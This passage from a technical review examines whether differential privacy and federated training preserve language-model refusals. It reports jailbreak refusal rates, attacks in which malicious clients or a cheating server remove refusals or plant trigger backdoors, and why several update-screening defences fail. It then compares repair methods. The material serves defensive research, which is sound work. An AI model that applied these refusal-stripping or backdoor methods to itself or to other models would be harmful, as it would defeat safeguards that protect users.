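Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*, tested the same Llama model, without further fine-tuning, against five kinds of jailbreak:

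| Attack | What the attacker does | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Visual role-play | Uses an image to give the model a character to play | 2.5% |
| FigStep | Writes the harmful request inside the image | 29.5% |
| MM-SafetyBench | Puts harmful phrases in the visual prompt | 76.0% |
| Jailbreak in Pieces | Splits the request between image and text | 98.5% |
| Adversarial images | Alters pixels to make a model comply | 99.5% |
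| Average | | 61.2% |

The average would be a poor measure of what private training does to this model. If the model stopped refusing FigStep requests altogether, the average would fall by only 5.9 points. Refusals under visual role-play can hardly fall, so that attack couldn't reveal a loss. Refusals under the other four attacks can fall, and a study should report each of them separately.

The refusal rate also doesn't show how many of the other answers were harmful, since a model might misread the text in a FigStep image and fill the list with harmless items.

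Huang and colleagues also asked the models questions designed to extract private information from photographs. The 11-billion-parameter Llama refused 93.8% of them, the highest rate of the ten models, while the 90-billion-parameter version refused 82.9%. A hospital would want to check that fine-tuning also preserves these refusals, since DP protects only the people in the training data, not a patient whose photo a user uploads later.

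Researchers could combine the two experiments by running these tests in the four-way comparison described earlier. They would first have to find settings under which the 11-billion-parameter model learns its task.

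## Does privacy noise stop clients who try to remove refusals?

Malicious clients can make a federated model answer harmful requests, and the usual amounts of privacy noise probably wouldn't stop them. The evidence is indirect, because the main experiments on refusals didn't use differential privacy (DP) and the experiments with DP measured other outcomes.

A malicious client trains on harmful requests paired with harmful answers, then sends its update to the server as the other clients do. The server doesn't receive the training data, so it can assess the client only by its update.

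### Three malicious clients out of ten

Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, were the first to demonstrate the problem. They trained LoRA adapters for Llama-2-7B over 100 rounds, with three of the ten clients taking part in each round. Seven clients had ordinary chatbot conversations from one of two datasets, LMSYS-Chat or WildChat. The other three had unsafe examples, either from a public dataset or written by a language model. The table gives the share of answers to AdvBench's harmful requests that a judge model counted as safe:

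| Honest clients' data | Unsafe data | No attack | Attack | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | Public | 66.2% | 26.0% | 84.2% |
| LMSYS-Chat | Generated | 66.2% | 11.4% | 83.1% |
| WildChat | Public | 43.3% | 12.3% | 82.1% |
| WildChat | Generated | 43.3% | 5.8% | 72.5% |

Helpfulness hardly changed with LMSYS-Chat and fell by at most 0.35 points with WildChat, so a server that tested only helpfulness could easily have missed the attack.

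The experiment started with the pre-trained Llama-2, not the chat version, so the model presumably learned to refuse from the honest clients' conversations, some of which contain refusals. The experiment shows that malicious clients can keep a federated model from learning to refuse, but not that they can remove alignment a developer has already trained in.

Ye and colleagues also tried six defences that compare the clients' updates and drop or down-weight suspicious ones. These defences changed the share of safe answers by between −5 and +5 percentage points. When the team measured the angles between updates, the honest and malicious ones did not form separate clusters. They argue that the updates look alike because both kinds of client teach the model to answer in detail without refusing.

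The small number of clients per round may also have contributed. With three clients drawn at random from ten, at least two are malicious in 18% of rounds, and a defence that relies on the majority will then favour the malicious clients.

For the repair in the last column, the server fine-tuned the model after training on 1,000 examples written by another language model. The examples mixed refusals of harmful requests with helpful answers to ordinary ones. This made the model safer than it had been without an attack. Examples from an existing dataset worked much less well, with 13% to 44% safe answers.

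### Attacks on models that already refuse

*PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2024) tested four aligned chat models, all with an attack success rate (ASR) below 4% before training. With malicious clients present, LoRA training raised the ASR above 70% by round 20 in most cases, although the adapters had less than 1% as many parameters as the model.

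For a test of defences, they trained Phi-3.5-mini, a small chat model from Microsoft, with 12 honest clients and three malicious ones. Every client took part in every round. The honest clients had medical exam questions, maths problems, or a split of six clients with each. The ASR on AdvBench started at 1.3% and ended as follows:

| Defence | Medical only | Maths only | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
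| None (plain averaging) | 83.5% | 49.5% | 77.5% |
| Median of each coordinate | 84.5% | 40.5% | 80.0% |
| Geometric median | 83.5% | 46.5% | 76.0% |
| DnC (removes outliers) | 1.0% | 85.5% | 82.5% |
| Clipping, then clustering | 0.0% | 3.0% | 81.0% |

Clipping combined with clustering worked when all the honest clients had the same task, but failed completely when some had a medical task and others had maths. Medical and maths clients presumably send quite different updates, so the malicious updates no longer stand out. A federation where one hospital trains on discharge letters and another on radiology reports could have the same problem. The maths model was less safe with DnC than with no defence, perhaps because DnC removed honest clients and kept malicious ones.

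In another experiment, the malicious clients took part only in the first five rounds. The ASR rose to as much as 57% on AdvBench and 65% on a second benchmark, then stayed about the same for the next six rounds of honest training. Honest clinical training may therefore not bring the refusals back after malicious clients leave.

For the last few rounds, three clients with safety data replaced all the others, and the ASR fell below 10%. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy fell by up to 3% on medical questions, the target task, and 20% on maths problems, which the clients hadn't trained on. Most of the loss was therefore outside the target task, although Li, Ngai and colleagues conclude that the repair significantly sacrifices accuracy on it.

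### Recognising malicious updates

Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, repeated the attack on Llama-3.1-8B and varied the number of malicious clients. They used three safety measures, all higher for safer models: a keyword test, a judge model, and a reward model that predicts how people would rate the answer. With LMSYS-Chat and the public unsafe data, they got these results:

| Malicious clients | Safe by keywords | Safe by judge | Reward score |
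|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8% | 75.8% | −1.55 |
| 20% | 60.8% | 20.8% | −3.70 |
| 30% | 51.7% | 14.8% | −3.97 |
| 40% | 43.3% | 7.3% | −4.47 |
| 50% | 45.8% | 7.7% | −4.33 |

Most of the damage came from the first 20%. The keyword test counted many more answers as safe than the judge did, so a federation that relied on that test would have underestimated the damage.

Unlike Ye and colleagues, Tao and colleagues found that malicious updates are recognisable. The difference is that they trained a classifier on labelled examples instead of comparing the clients with each other. Before the real training began, they simulated honest and malicious clients and recorded how each one changed the B matrices in the model's first layer. They scaled each change to length 1, so that only its direction x mattered, and fitted

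Pr(malicious) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·x + c)),

where the vector a and the number c come from the labelled examples. During federated training, the server gives less weight to clients with a high score.

In the best version, each client also trains a second adapter that is used only for detection and never enters the shared model. With 30% malicious clients, this version raised the share of responses the judge rated safe from 14.8% to 77.1%, slightly above the 75.8% without an attack. With 50% malicious clients, the share still reached 75.4%. The two simpler versions were less reliable. On Qwen2.5-7B, they reached 58.5% and 56.7%, while the best version reached 96.9%.

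The classifier's task is easier here than it would be in practice because its labelled examples came from the same datasets as the attack, although Tao and colleagues excluded the samples used in the attack. A client with a different kind of unsafe data might get a lower score. The classifier also has to be retrained for each base model and requires every client to start its adapter from the same random values. The second adapter helps only if a malicious client trains it as instructed.

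### What clipping and noise can do

If ten hospitals have equal weight and client-level clipping limits each update to length 1 (C = 1), one malicious hospital can move the average by at most 0.1 per round. Without clipping, an update of length 100 could move the average by 10 and overwhelm the other updates.

But the malicious clients in these experiments trained in the ordinary way, so their updates may not have been unusually long. Clipping would then shorten honest and malicious updates about equally, and three malicious clients out of ten would keep about 30% of the influence. Updates from honest clients training on clinical notes would also do little to counteract the malicious ones, since the notes contain few refusals.

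Noise makes the malicious push less precise but doesn't cancel it. If three of the ten hospitals push in the same direction in every round, they can move the model by 0.3 per round, or 30 over 100 rounds. With a noise multiplier of σ = 1, the noise along that direction has a standard deviation of 0.1 after one round and only 1 after 100 rounds.

Matching the push would take σ = 30. With the 4.2 million trained parameters of the earlier example, the noise in each round would then have a length of about 6,100, on an update of length at most 1. A model is unlikely to learn anything useful under those conditions. The formal guarantee doesn't help much either, since the bound for a group of clients weakens exponentially with the size of the group. (These calculations are inferences from how DP works, and no experiment has checked them on refusals.)

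A larger federation is better protected. Three malicious clients among 1,000 could move the average by only 0.003 per round. This protection comes from clipping and the many honest clients, and would exist without noise.

The closest test on language models is one of the comparison methods in *Safe-FedLLM*. FLAME removes outlying updates, clips the rest and adds a small amount of noise. With 30% malicious clients, it changed the judge's safe share as follows:

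| Honest and unsafe data | No defence | FLAME |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat, public | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| WildChat, public | 7.9% | 6.0% |
| LMSYS-Chat, generated | 12.3% | 14.8% |
| WildChat, generated | 5.8% | 5.6% |

FLAME did almost nothing to stop clients from removing refusals. Its noise is smaller than a strong DP guarantee requires, so this result is only weak evidence about DP.

All of this assumes that the server clips the updates and adds the noise. If the clients do this themselves, a malicious client can skip both steps. When each client adds a share of the noise under secure aggregation, skipping the noise also weakens everyone else's privacy. If three of ten clients leave out their share, the standard deviation of the total noise falls to √0.7, or 84%, of its intended value, which raises ε by roughly 20%.

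### Backdoors under privacy noise

Researchers have tested DP more directly against backdoors, in which a hidden trigger makes the model give the attacker's chosen output. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested small models that classify handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and the sentiment of tweets (Sentiment-140). Each client ran example-level DP-SGD, and a fifth of the clients in each round were malicious.

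When the clients' digits were evenly mixed and ε was 1, noise made the backdoor much less successful. Six defences that look for suspicious updates lowered its success only slightly more, because the noise had made honest and malicious updates look alike and the defences removed both almost indiscriminately.

The same conflict appears when clients have uneven shares of the digits. The table gives the backdoor's success rate, with two of the six defences. FreqFed, like FLAME, groups similar updates and discards the rest:

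| ε | Malicious clients skip the noise, no defence | They add the noise, no defence | They add it, FLAME | They add it, FreqFed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 77.3% | 65.2% | 60.7% |
| 5 | 100.0% | 96.6% | 69.3% | 12.1% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 96.9% | 13.2% | 11.4% |

Because there are ten digits, a rate near 10% probably means the backdoor failed. At ε = 10, the noise barely weakened the backdoor, but both defences stopped it. At ε = 1, the noise helped somewhat, but the defences added little protection and lowered the classifier's accuracy from 79% to 55% with FLAME and 64% with FreqFed. A federation using these defences would have been safer from this backdoor with the weaker privacy of ε = 10.

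Noise gave tweet classifiers almost no protection. At ε = 1, the backdoor succeeded 98.9% of the time when malicious clients added the noise and 99.7% when they didn't. However, these classifiers chose the correct one of two labels only about 60% of the time, so they had barely learned the task.

Malicious clients that skip the noise are often easier to catch because their updates look unusually clean. The paper's main result is that malicious clients succeed more often when they control their own noise. Across all four datasets and six defences, these clients succeeded 90.3% of the time on average, compared with 57.5% for clients that added the noise as instructed and 51.9% for clients that added none.

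Malicious clients can't skip noise that the server adds. In one digit-classification experiment, extra noise at the server cut the backdoor's success rate from 99.9% to 42.5%, but it also cut accuracy from 88.2% to 11.2%, about the same as guessing.

Backdoor results may overstate how well noise protects refusals. To plant a backdoor, malicious clients have to teach the model something that no honest client's data contain. Refusals, however, can weaken even in honest fine-tuning, as they did when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models on everyday instructions, so honest clients' updates may help malicious clients remove them. This is an inference, and small digit classifiers are in any case a poor guide to chat models.

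### Hiding updates or inspecting them

Defences such as Tao and colleagues' classifier rely on inspecting each client's contribution, which DP and secure aggregation hide. How badly such defences conflict with privacy depends on the kind of privacy.

Example-level noise may weaken some defences more than others. In the earlier DP-SGD step, the noise had a total length of 2 but only 0.001 along any one direction. Two honest clients' noisy gradients would lie about 2.8 apart. If one of them turned malicious and shifted its gradient by 0.1, that distance would grow by only about 0.002, which is hard to distinguish from chance. But along the direction of the shift, the change would be 100 times as large as the noise. A classifier already trained to recognise that direction might therefore still work where comparisons between clients fail, though Tao and colleagues' main experiments didn't include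 DP.

Malicious clients are much harder to detect when each client adds the full client-level noise itself, because the noise that hides a client's data from the server also hides whether those data are unsafe. If everything a client sends is private at ε = 1, then, ignoring δ, no detector can flag malicious clients that add their noise more than e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as often as honest ones. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of honest clients would therefore catch at most 14% of these malicious clients.

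Li, Wang and colleagues point out that secure aggregation disables defences that inspect individual clients but leaves a backdoor in the sum of the updates intact.

Clients also have good reasons to hide their updates, since the server may be malicious. In *When the Aggregator Cheats*, Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied a server that makes a medical, mental-health or legal chatbot advertise a particular business when a trigger appears. The server partly reconstructed the clients' training text from their updates and used it to plant the backdoor. With models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the backdoor worked nearly every time, and ordinary answers stayed almost as good as before.

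The server did worse without access to the updates. In a medical test, when it used public medical questions instead, it got the advertisement into only 32% of triggered answers. With purely synthetic questions it reached 93%, but the quality of ordinary answers fell from 7.7 to 4.7 out of 10.

Noise added by the clients could make the reconstruction harder, but it may also stop the model from learning. Zhu and colleagues reportedly found that training stayed stable only up to σ = 0.0001 with C = 5, and did not count this as a practical DP defence. At that noise level, one clipped contribution could be at least 10,000 times as large as the noise, so the privacy guarantee would be meaningless.

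An honest server can avoid the conflict when checking refusals by testing the averaged model on a set of harmful requests after every round, which works even under secure aggregation. The test can't identify the malicious client, and it would probably miss a backdoor because the server doesn't know the trigger. But it would show a fall in refusals within a few rounds, early enough for the server to return to the last model that passed or repair the current one with its own safety data. Neither the test nor these fixes would reveal more about the clients' data than the model already does.

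## How can refusals be kept or restored without weakening privacy?

A repair that uses only the privately trained model and public data does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because differential privacy is preserved under post-processing. Safeguards applied before or during private training can also leave the guarantee intact, but they need more care. Preserving refusals is hardest when the safety data are themselves private, because the noise added for privacy then affects what the model learns from the examples that teach it to refuse.

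### Repairs after private training

The simplest repair is to train the model briefly on public examples of harmful requests paired with refusals. Small amounts of this data have worked without DP. Ten examples were enough to repair models that Guo and colleagues had fine-tuned on 100 examples, and Ye and colleagues used 1,000 on their server. A privately trained model might need more if noise has also disrupted its refusals.

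A federation can also move the weights part of the way back to those of the aligned model, W₀. With LoRA, the private model's weights are W₀ + BA, and the halfway point is W₀ + ½BA, which halves both the learned change and the noise. By Guo and colleagues' formula, halving a small movement reduces its effect on refusals to a quarter. How much of the task improvement remains depends on how close training came to the minimum of the loss. If training reached the minimum of a quadratic loss, the halfway model keeps three quarters of the improvement. Private training often stops well short of the minimum, and then the halfway model keeps closer to half.

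Such repairs add to the privacy loss if choosing their settings involves private data. A hospital that tries ten mixing weights and keeps the one that scores best on its own notes has used those notes again, and has to include that use in its total privacy loss. Choosing the weight by the refusal rate on public prompts adds no privacy loss.

### SafeMERGE

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, change only the layers where fine-tuning seems to have damaged safety. Their method works on a model that someone has already fine-tuned with LoRA:

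1. Train a second adapter on public harmful requests with safe answers. The team tried 100 to 2,500 examples and kept the least harmful result, which can serve for any later task.
2. For each layer, subtract the base model's weights from the aligned chat model's. Call the difference V.
3. Multiply the task adapter's change to that layer, ΔW, by VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the length of V. Then compute the cosine ρ between ΔW and the result. A ρ near 1 means that the multiplication barely turned ΔW.
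4. If ρ is below a threshold τ, replace ΔW with αΔW + (1 − α)ΔWₛ, where ΔWₛ is the safety adapter's change and α is between 0 and 1. Leave the other layers alone.

The best thresholds were usually between 0.6 and 0.8. The table shows four chat models before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on the biomedical questions of PubMedQA, and after merging. Harmfulness is the share of answers that a judge model, Llama Guard 3, flagged as unsafe on two sets of harmful requests:

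| Model | Harmful, DirectHarm | Harmful, HEx-PHI | PubMedQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.0% → 12.5% → 8.1% | 2.0% → 6.2% → 4.3% | 55.2% → 72.6% → 72.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.3% → 23.5% → 9.1% | 7.9% → 12.2% → 6.8% | 74.4% → 78.8% → 79.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2% → 26.0% → 8.5% | 11.5% → 13.2% → 5.9% | 73.6% → 79.6% → 80.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.2% → 20.2% → 11.1% | 13.2% → 17.8% → 8.7% | 73.2% → 78.8% → 79.5% |

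The three newer models ended up less harmful than they started, presumably because the safety adapter adds new refusals as well as restoring old ones. Merging all of Llama 2's weights with the original chat model brought the DirectHarm score down to the same 8.1%, but PubMedQA accuracy fell to 64.5%. The main comparison doesn't include over-refusal, which a safety adapter could well increase.

The main experiments didn't use DP, and privacy noise could make step 3 unreliable. When noise makes up most of ΔW, ρ depends almost entirely on V. If V weights half of the possible directions equally and the rest at zero, pure noise has a ρ of about √0.5, or 0.71, whatever the hospital's data contain. That is close to 0.7, the best threshold for Llama 2, so the test might select layers by the shape of V rather than by the damage done to them. This is an inference from the formula, and a federation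 could check it by computing ρ for an adapter that contains only noise.

### Penalties during training

Training can also penalize the model for moving away from its aligned weights θ₀. A penalty of ½λ times the squared distance from θ₀ has the gradient λ(θ − θ₀), where θ is the current model's weights. This gradient is the same for every record and depends only on θ₀, which is public, and θ, which is already differentially private. The server can therefore add it after clipping and noise without weakening the privacy guarantee.

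Adding the penalty to each record's loss before clipping is also safe, but it changes what clipping does. Suppose a record's task gradient is (3, 0), the penalty's gradient is (0, 4) and the clipping norm is C = 1:

- Clipped together, they give (0.6, 0.8). The penalty has used up part of the clipping norm, and the task's share falls from 1 to 0.6.
- If the penalty comes afterwards, the result is (1, 4). The task keeps its full share, but the penalty is now four times as strong as the task instead of a third stronger.

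A value of λ that works without DP may therefore be wrong with it.

Such a penalty shrinks the learned change as well as the noise. Suppose it pulls the weights back by 1% of their distance from the starting point at every step. After 1,000 steps, a constant gradient has moved the model as far as 100 steps would without the penalty, instead of 1,000. The accumulated noise is about 7 times as large as one step's noise, instead of 32 times. The learned change has shrunk tenfold and the noise less than fivefold, so the penalty protects refusals mainly by making the model learn less.

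Training can use public safety examples in much the same way. Al Mamun and colleagues' federated model kept a high safety score when such examples made up 3% of each client's data. Under example-level DP, a client could compute the gradient of these examples separately and add it without noise, since they need no privacy protection. Under client-level DP, the server could take a training step on them after each round. Mixing them into the private records would also preserve privacy, but DP would then clip their gradients and add noise for no benefit.

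### RefusalGuard

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, penalise movement only in directions that matter for refusing. They freeze the model's weights and train small edits to its hidden states, or activations. Before training, they find a few directions in the aligned model's hidden states that carry its refusals. The loss is then

task loss + λ · (average squared length of the edit along the refusal directions).

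If the only refusal direction is the first axis, an edit of (0.5, 2, 0) has a penalty of 0.5² = 0.25, and the 2 adds nothing. The model can still learn its task in the other directions.

The refusal directions can come from a public model and public prompts, but the method computes the edits on the hidden states of the training records. Unlike the gradient of a penalty on the weights, this penalty's gradient therefore depends directly on private data and has to be clipped and noised with the rest. Computing the penalty on public text would avoid this, though Asif and Amiri didn't test that version.

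They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmless medical exam questions from MedQA, without DP or federation:

| Measure | Ordinary LoRA | RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA accuracy | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| ASR, AdvBench | 35.0% | 4.0% |
| ASR, DirectHarm4 | 33.0% | 5.2% |
| ASR, JailbreakBench | 38.0% | 4.5% |
| AdvBench answers rated most harmful | 42% | 24% |

The last row is hard to reconcile with the others. Asif and Amiri report that the RefusalGuard model refused 96% of the AdvBench requests, yet 24% of its answers were rated at or near the maximum for harmfulness, so at least 20% must have counted as both refusals and severely harmful. Either the keyword or judge used to detect refusals counted too many answers as refusals, or the harmfulness rating was too strict, so the real gain may be much smaller than the gain measured by ASR.

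The comparison with LoRA also mixes two changes, since RefusalGuard trains edits to hidden states instead of adapters. In another analysis, Llama 3.1's ASR rose from 7% to 41% during ordinary fine-tuning and from 7% to 12% during fine-tuning with RefusalGuard.

The penalty would probably do little against privacy noise and should help mostly against damage learned during fine-tuning. One analysis uses four refusal directions, and Llama 3.1's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions. A random edit would have only about 0.1% of its squared length along those four directions, leaving the penalty little to remove.

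### Filtering records before training

A federation can remove or rewrite harmful records before private training. If a fixed public model is applied to each record separately, the privacy guarantee stays the same, because adding one record to the raw data adds at most one record to the filtered data. Rules that compare records don't have this property.

Suppose a hospital has three notes, A, B and C, with harmfulness scores of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.45. The table shows what three rules keep with and without note A:

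| Rule | Kept with A | Kept without A | Records that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of at most 0.5 | A, B, C | B, C | 1 |
| The two lowest scores | A, B | B, C | 2 |
| At most 0.05 above the average score | A | B, C | 3 |

Under the second rule, removing A also brings C in, so the training sets differ by two records. If training is private at ε = 1, the guarantee for A weakens to ε = 2, with a somewhat larger δ. Under the third rule, removing A raises the average enough to let in both B and C, and the guarantee weakens to ε = 3. In a set of 5,000 notes, a single note could shift the average past the scores of hundreds of others. The hospital can avoid the problem by using public notes to set the cutoff.

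Whether ranking notes requires privacy accounting also depends on the unit of privacy. Under client-level DP, a hospital can rank its own notes by any method without extra accounting, because the guarantee already covers everything the hospital contributes. Ranking notes across hospitals would still require accounting.

### FedDetox

*FedDetox* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) filters each client's data on the client's device. The filter is MobileBERT, a 25-million-parameter classifier trained on about 14,000 public prompts to imitate the much larger Llama Guard 3. Each client runs the classifier on every prompt before training. If the classifier flags a prompt as unsafe, the client replaces the record with a preference pair in which a standard refusal is preferred and the original answer is rejected.

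The experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and ten clients, two of which took part in each of 100 rounds. About 40% of the 16,000 prompts were harmful. The clients trained LoRA adapters by direct preference optimisation (DPO), without differential privacy:

| Test | Original model | Trained without filter | FedDetox |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, AdvBench | 10.8% | 30.8% | 14.0% |
| ASR, fixed role-play jailbreaks | 83.6% | 78.5% | 74.8% |
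| ASR, jailbreaks refined by trial and error | 67.0% | 77.0% | 61.0% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts answered | 92.8% | 97.2% | 94.4% |
| TruthfulQA | 46.9% | 33.9% | 38.9% |
| GSM8K | 60.7% | 53.5% | 55.4% |

The filter restored most of the refusals on plain requests and did not make the model refuse more harmless prompts. It recovered less than half of the loss on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. A model trained only on harmless data scored 45.8% on this test.

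Deleting the flagged records instead of replacing them gave an attack success rate of 25.6% on AdvBench. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a model must be trained on refusals to keep refusing. Harmful records that the classifier missed could also explain part of the damage, since the refusal pairs would counteract those records too.

Replacing records fits DP well in theory because the classifier is fixed and treats each record separately, so one raw record still becomes one training record. However, hospital data contain far fewer harmful requests than the data in this experiment, so the filter would produce few refusal pairs. It might also flag ordinary notes about overdoses or self-harm and train the model to refuse questions about them.

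### When the safety data are private

The examples of good behaviour can also be sensitive. For instance, doctors may mark which of two replies to a real patient is safer. For this reason, the preference training of Bhujel's medical chatbot used DP-SGD, which adds noise to the training updates.

DPO may suffer more from this noise than supervised training does. For one pair of answers, the gradient has the form

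−βψ · (∇log π(preferred) − ∇log π(rejected)),

where π is the model's probability for an answer, β is a constant, often 0.1, and ψ is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5. Two answers to the same prompt share much of their wording and style, so their gradients partly cancel.

Suppose the gradient is (10, 1) for the preferred answer and (10, −1) for the rejected one. Supervised training on the preferred answer uses a gradient of length about 10, which clipping shortens to C = 1. DPO multiplies the difference between the two gradients, (0, 2), by 0.05, giving a gradient of length 0.1. With the same C, both methods get the same noise, so the DPO signal is ten times weaker relative to the noise.

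Lowering C to 0.1 would fix this example, because the noise would shrink as well. DPO would remain at a disadvantage only if the differences left after the cancellation vary more in direction from pair to pair than supervised gradients do. If noise scales with the number of records as described earlier, a signal a tenth as strong would need ten times as many pairs. That sample-size rule is an untested conjecture.

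One result is consistent with the idea. In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran DPO with DP-SGD on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness preference data. Even at ε = 16, the test loss fell only from 0.693 to 0.688, while ordinary DPO reached 0.62. Varying the clipping norm from 0.1 to 100 made no clear difference.

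But the same result would occur if there was too much noise for any kind of training to work. If the run updated all three billion weights with the batch size of 64 used elsewhere in the paper, and σ was 0.5, the noise at each step was over 400 times as large as the largest possible clipped gradient. A supervised run with the same settings would show whether DPO itself is the problem.

### Protecting only the preference

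PrivDPO, a method from Jiang and colleagues, avoids most of this noise by hiding only which answer the annotator preferred. It treats the prompt and both answers as public.

Swapping the preferred and rejected answers changes the gradient only along one line, the difference between the two answers' gradients. PrivDPO therefore randomises a single number, ψ, and adds no noise to the weights. It replaces ψ with

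- ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), or
- ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1), otherwise.

At ε = 1 and ψ = 0.5, the two values are 1.08 with probability 73% and −1.08 with probability 27%. The average is still 0.5, so over many pairs the model moves in the right direction. An observer who sees one update can't be sure which answer the annotator chose, because the opposite choice could produce the same two updates, with the probabilities reversed.

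The table gives the share of test pairs in which training favoured the answer that people preferred:

| Model | Ordinary DPO | PrivDPO, ε = 1 | PrivDPO, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 62.5% | 59.8% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.8% | 63.6% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66.2% | 64.9% | 61.1% |

GPT-4.1 also compared the models' answers, judging helpfulness and harmlessness together. At ε = 0.5, PrivDPO's answers beat those of ordinary DPO 48.7% of the time for Qwen and 42.7% for Llama. A combined judgement can't show whether the model refuses harmful requests, since an answer can win by being more helpful even if it is less safe.

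These values of ε aren't comparable with the ε = 16 of the DP-SGD run, because that run protected the text as well. PrivDPO would suit a federation whose doctors rate answers to public harmful prompts and want to keep their ratings private. It would not protect a patient whose words appear in the prompt.

### DP-AdamW

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment*, aim to protect the whole example, including its text. Their optimiser, DP-AdamW, is Tang and colleagues' corrected private Adam with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step.

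A reward model scored answers to 300 prompts about facts, reasoning, summaries and creative writing. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained by DPO with DP-AdamW, the average score was 1.49 at ε = 1, 1.70 at ε = 2, 1.88 at ε = 3 and 1.87 without privacy. With DP-SGD, it was 1.69 at ε = 3 and 1.65 without privacy. DP-AdamW's lead was about as large without privacy as at ε = 3, so it probably comes from a better optimiser rather than better handling of the noise. The evaluation has no separate test of harmlessness.

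The privacy claim is also uncertain. As published, the algorithm clips the gradient of the whole batch instead of each example's gradient, then adds noise without dividing it by the batch size. By the paper's formula, at ε = 3 the noise in each coordinate would be about seven times the maximum length of the clipped gradient. A model trained with that much noise could hardly match one trained without privacy. The paper elsewhere names a different accounting method, which would allow less noise, so the scores are weak evidence of how much a given ε harms the model.

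### Private steering vectors

In *PSA*, Goel, Hu and colleagues (2025) adjust the model's activations while it answers, without changing its weights. They start with prompts that each have a desirable and an undesirable answer. At a chosen layer, they subtract the activations for the undesirable answer from those for the desirable one, then clip and rescale each difference to a length of at most 1. They average the differences and add Gaussian noise once to get a steering vector, which they add to that layer's activations for every user.

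The noise affects a few thousand numbers per layer instead of millions of weights, and the method computes each vector only once. After that, answering any number of questions is post-processing. The guarantee covers each prompt with both of its answers, but the privacy loss grows with the number of layers, so five layers at ε = 2 each add up to ε = 10. Goel and colleagues add noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, for a stated ε of around 2. In Llama 2, with 4,096 activations per layer, that noise has a length of about 1.3, longer than the averaged vector can be, but its standard deviation along the vector's direction is only 0.02.

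They report little loss of performance across seven behaviours, including refusal. In the test, the model chooses between two supplied answers, so it could pick the refusal and still write a harmful answer when it has to produce its own.

If the safety examples are public, the vector needs no noise. A hospital could then add it to a privately trained model without weakening the privacy guarantee, and remove it if the model began to refuse harmless questions.

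### Which remedies have been tested with private federated training?

None of the main experiments on these six methods combined DP with federated training:

| Method | Privacy cost of the safety step | DP tested | Federation tested | Test of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMERGE | None, if its settings don't depend on private data | No | No | Yes |
| RefusalGuard | None beyond private training, if clipping covers the penalty | No | No | Yes |
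| FedDetox | None, with a fixed classifier | No | Yes | Yes |
| PrivDPO | ε = 0.5 or 1 for each preference | Yes, preferences only | No | Only as part of a combined rating |
| DP-AdamW | Stated ε from 1 to 10 for each example | Yes, but the accounting is unclear | No | No |
| Private steering | Stated ε of around 2, and more layers cost more | Yes | No | Multiple choice only |

SafeMERGE would be the easiest to try on an existing private federated model, since it needs no retraining and runs on an ordinary processor. FedDetox would need a new training run with example-level DP-SGD on each client. Client-level DP would be a poor choice for that experiment because only two clients take part in each round.
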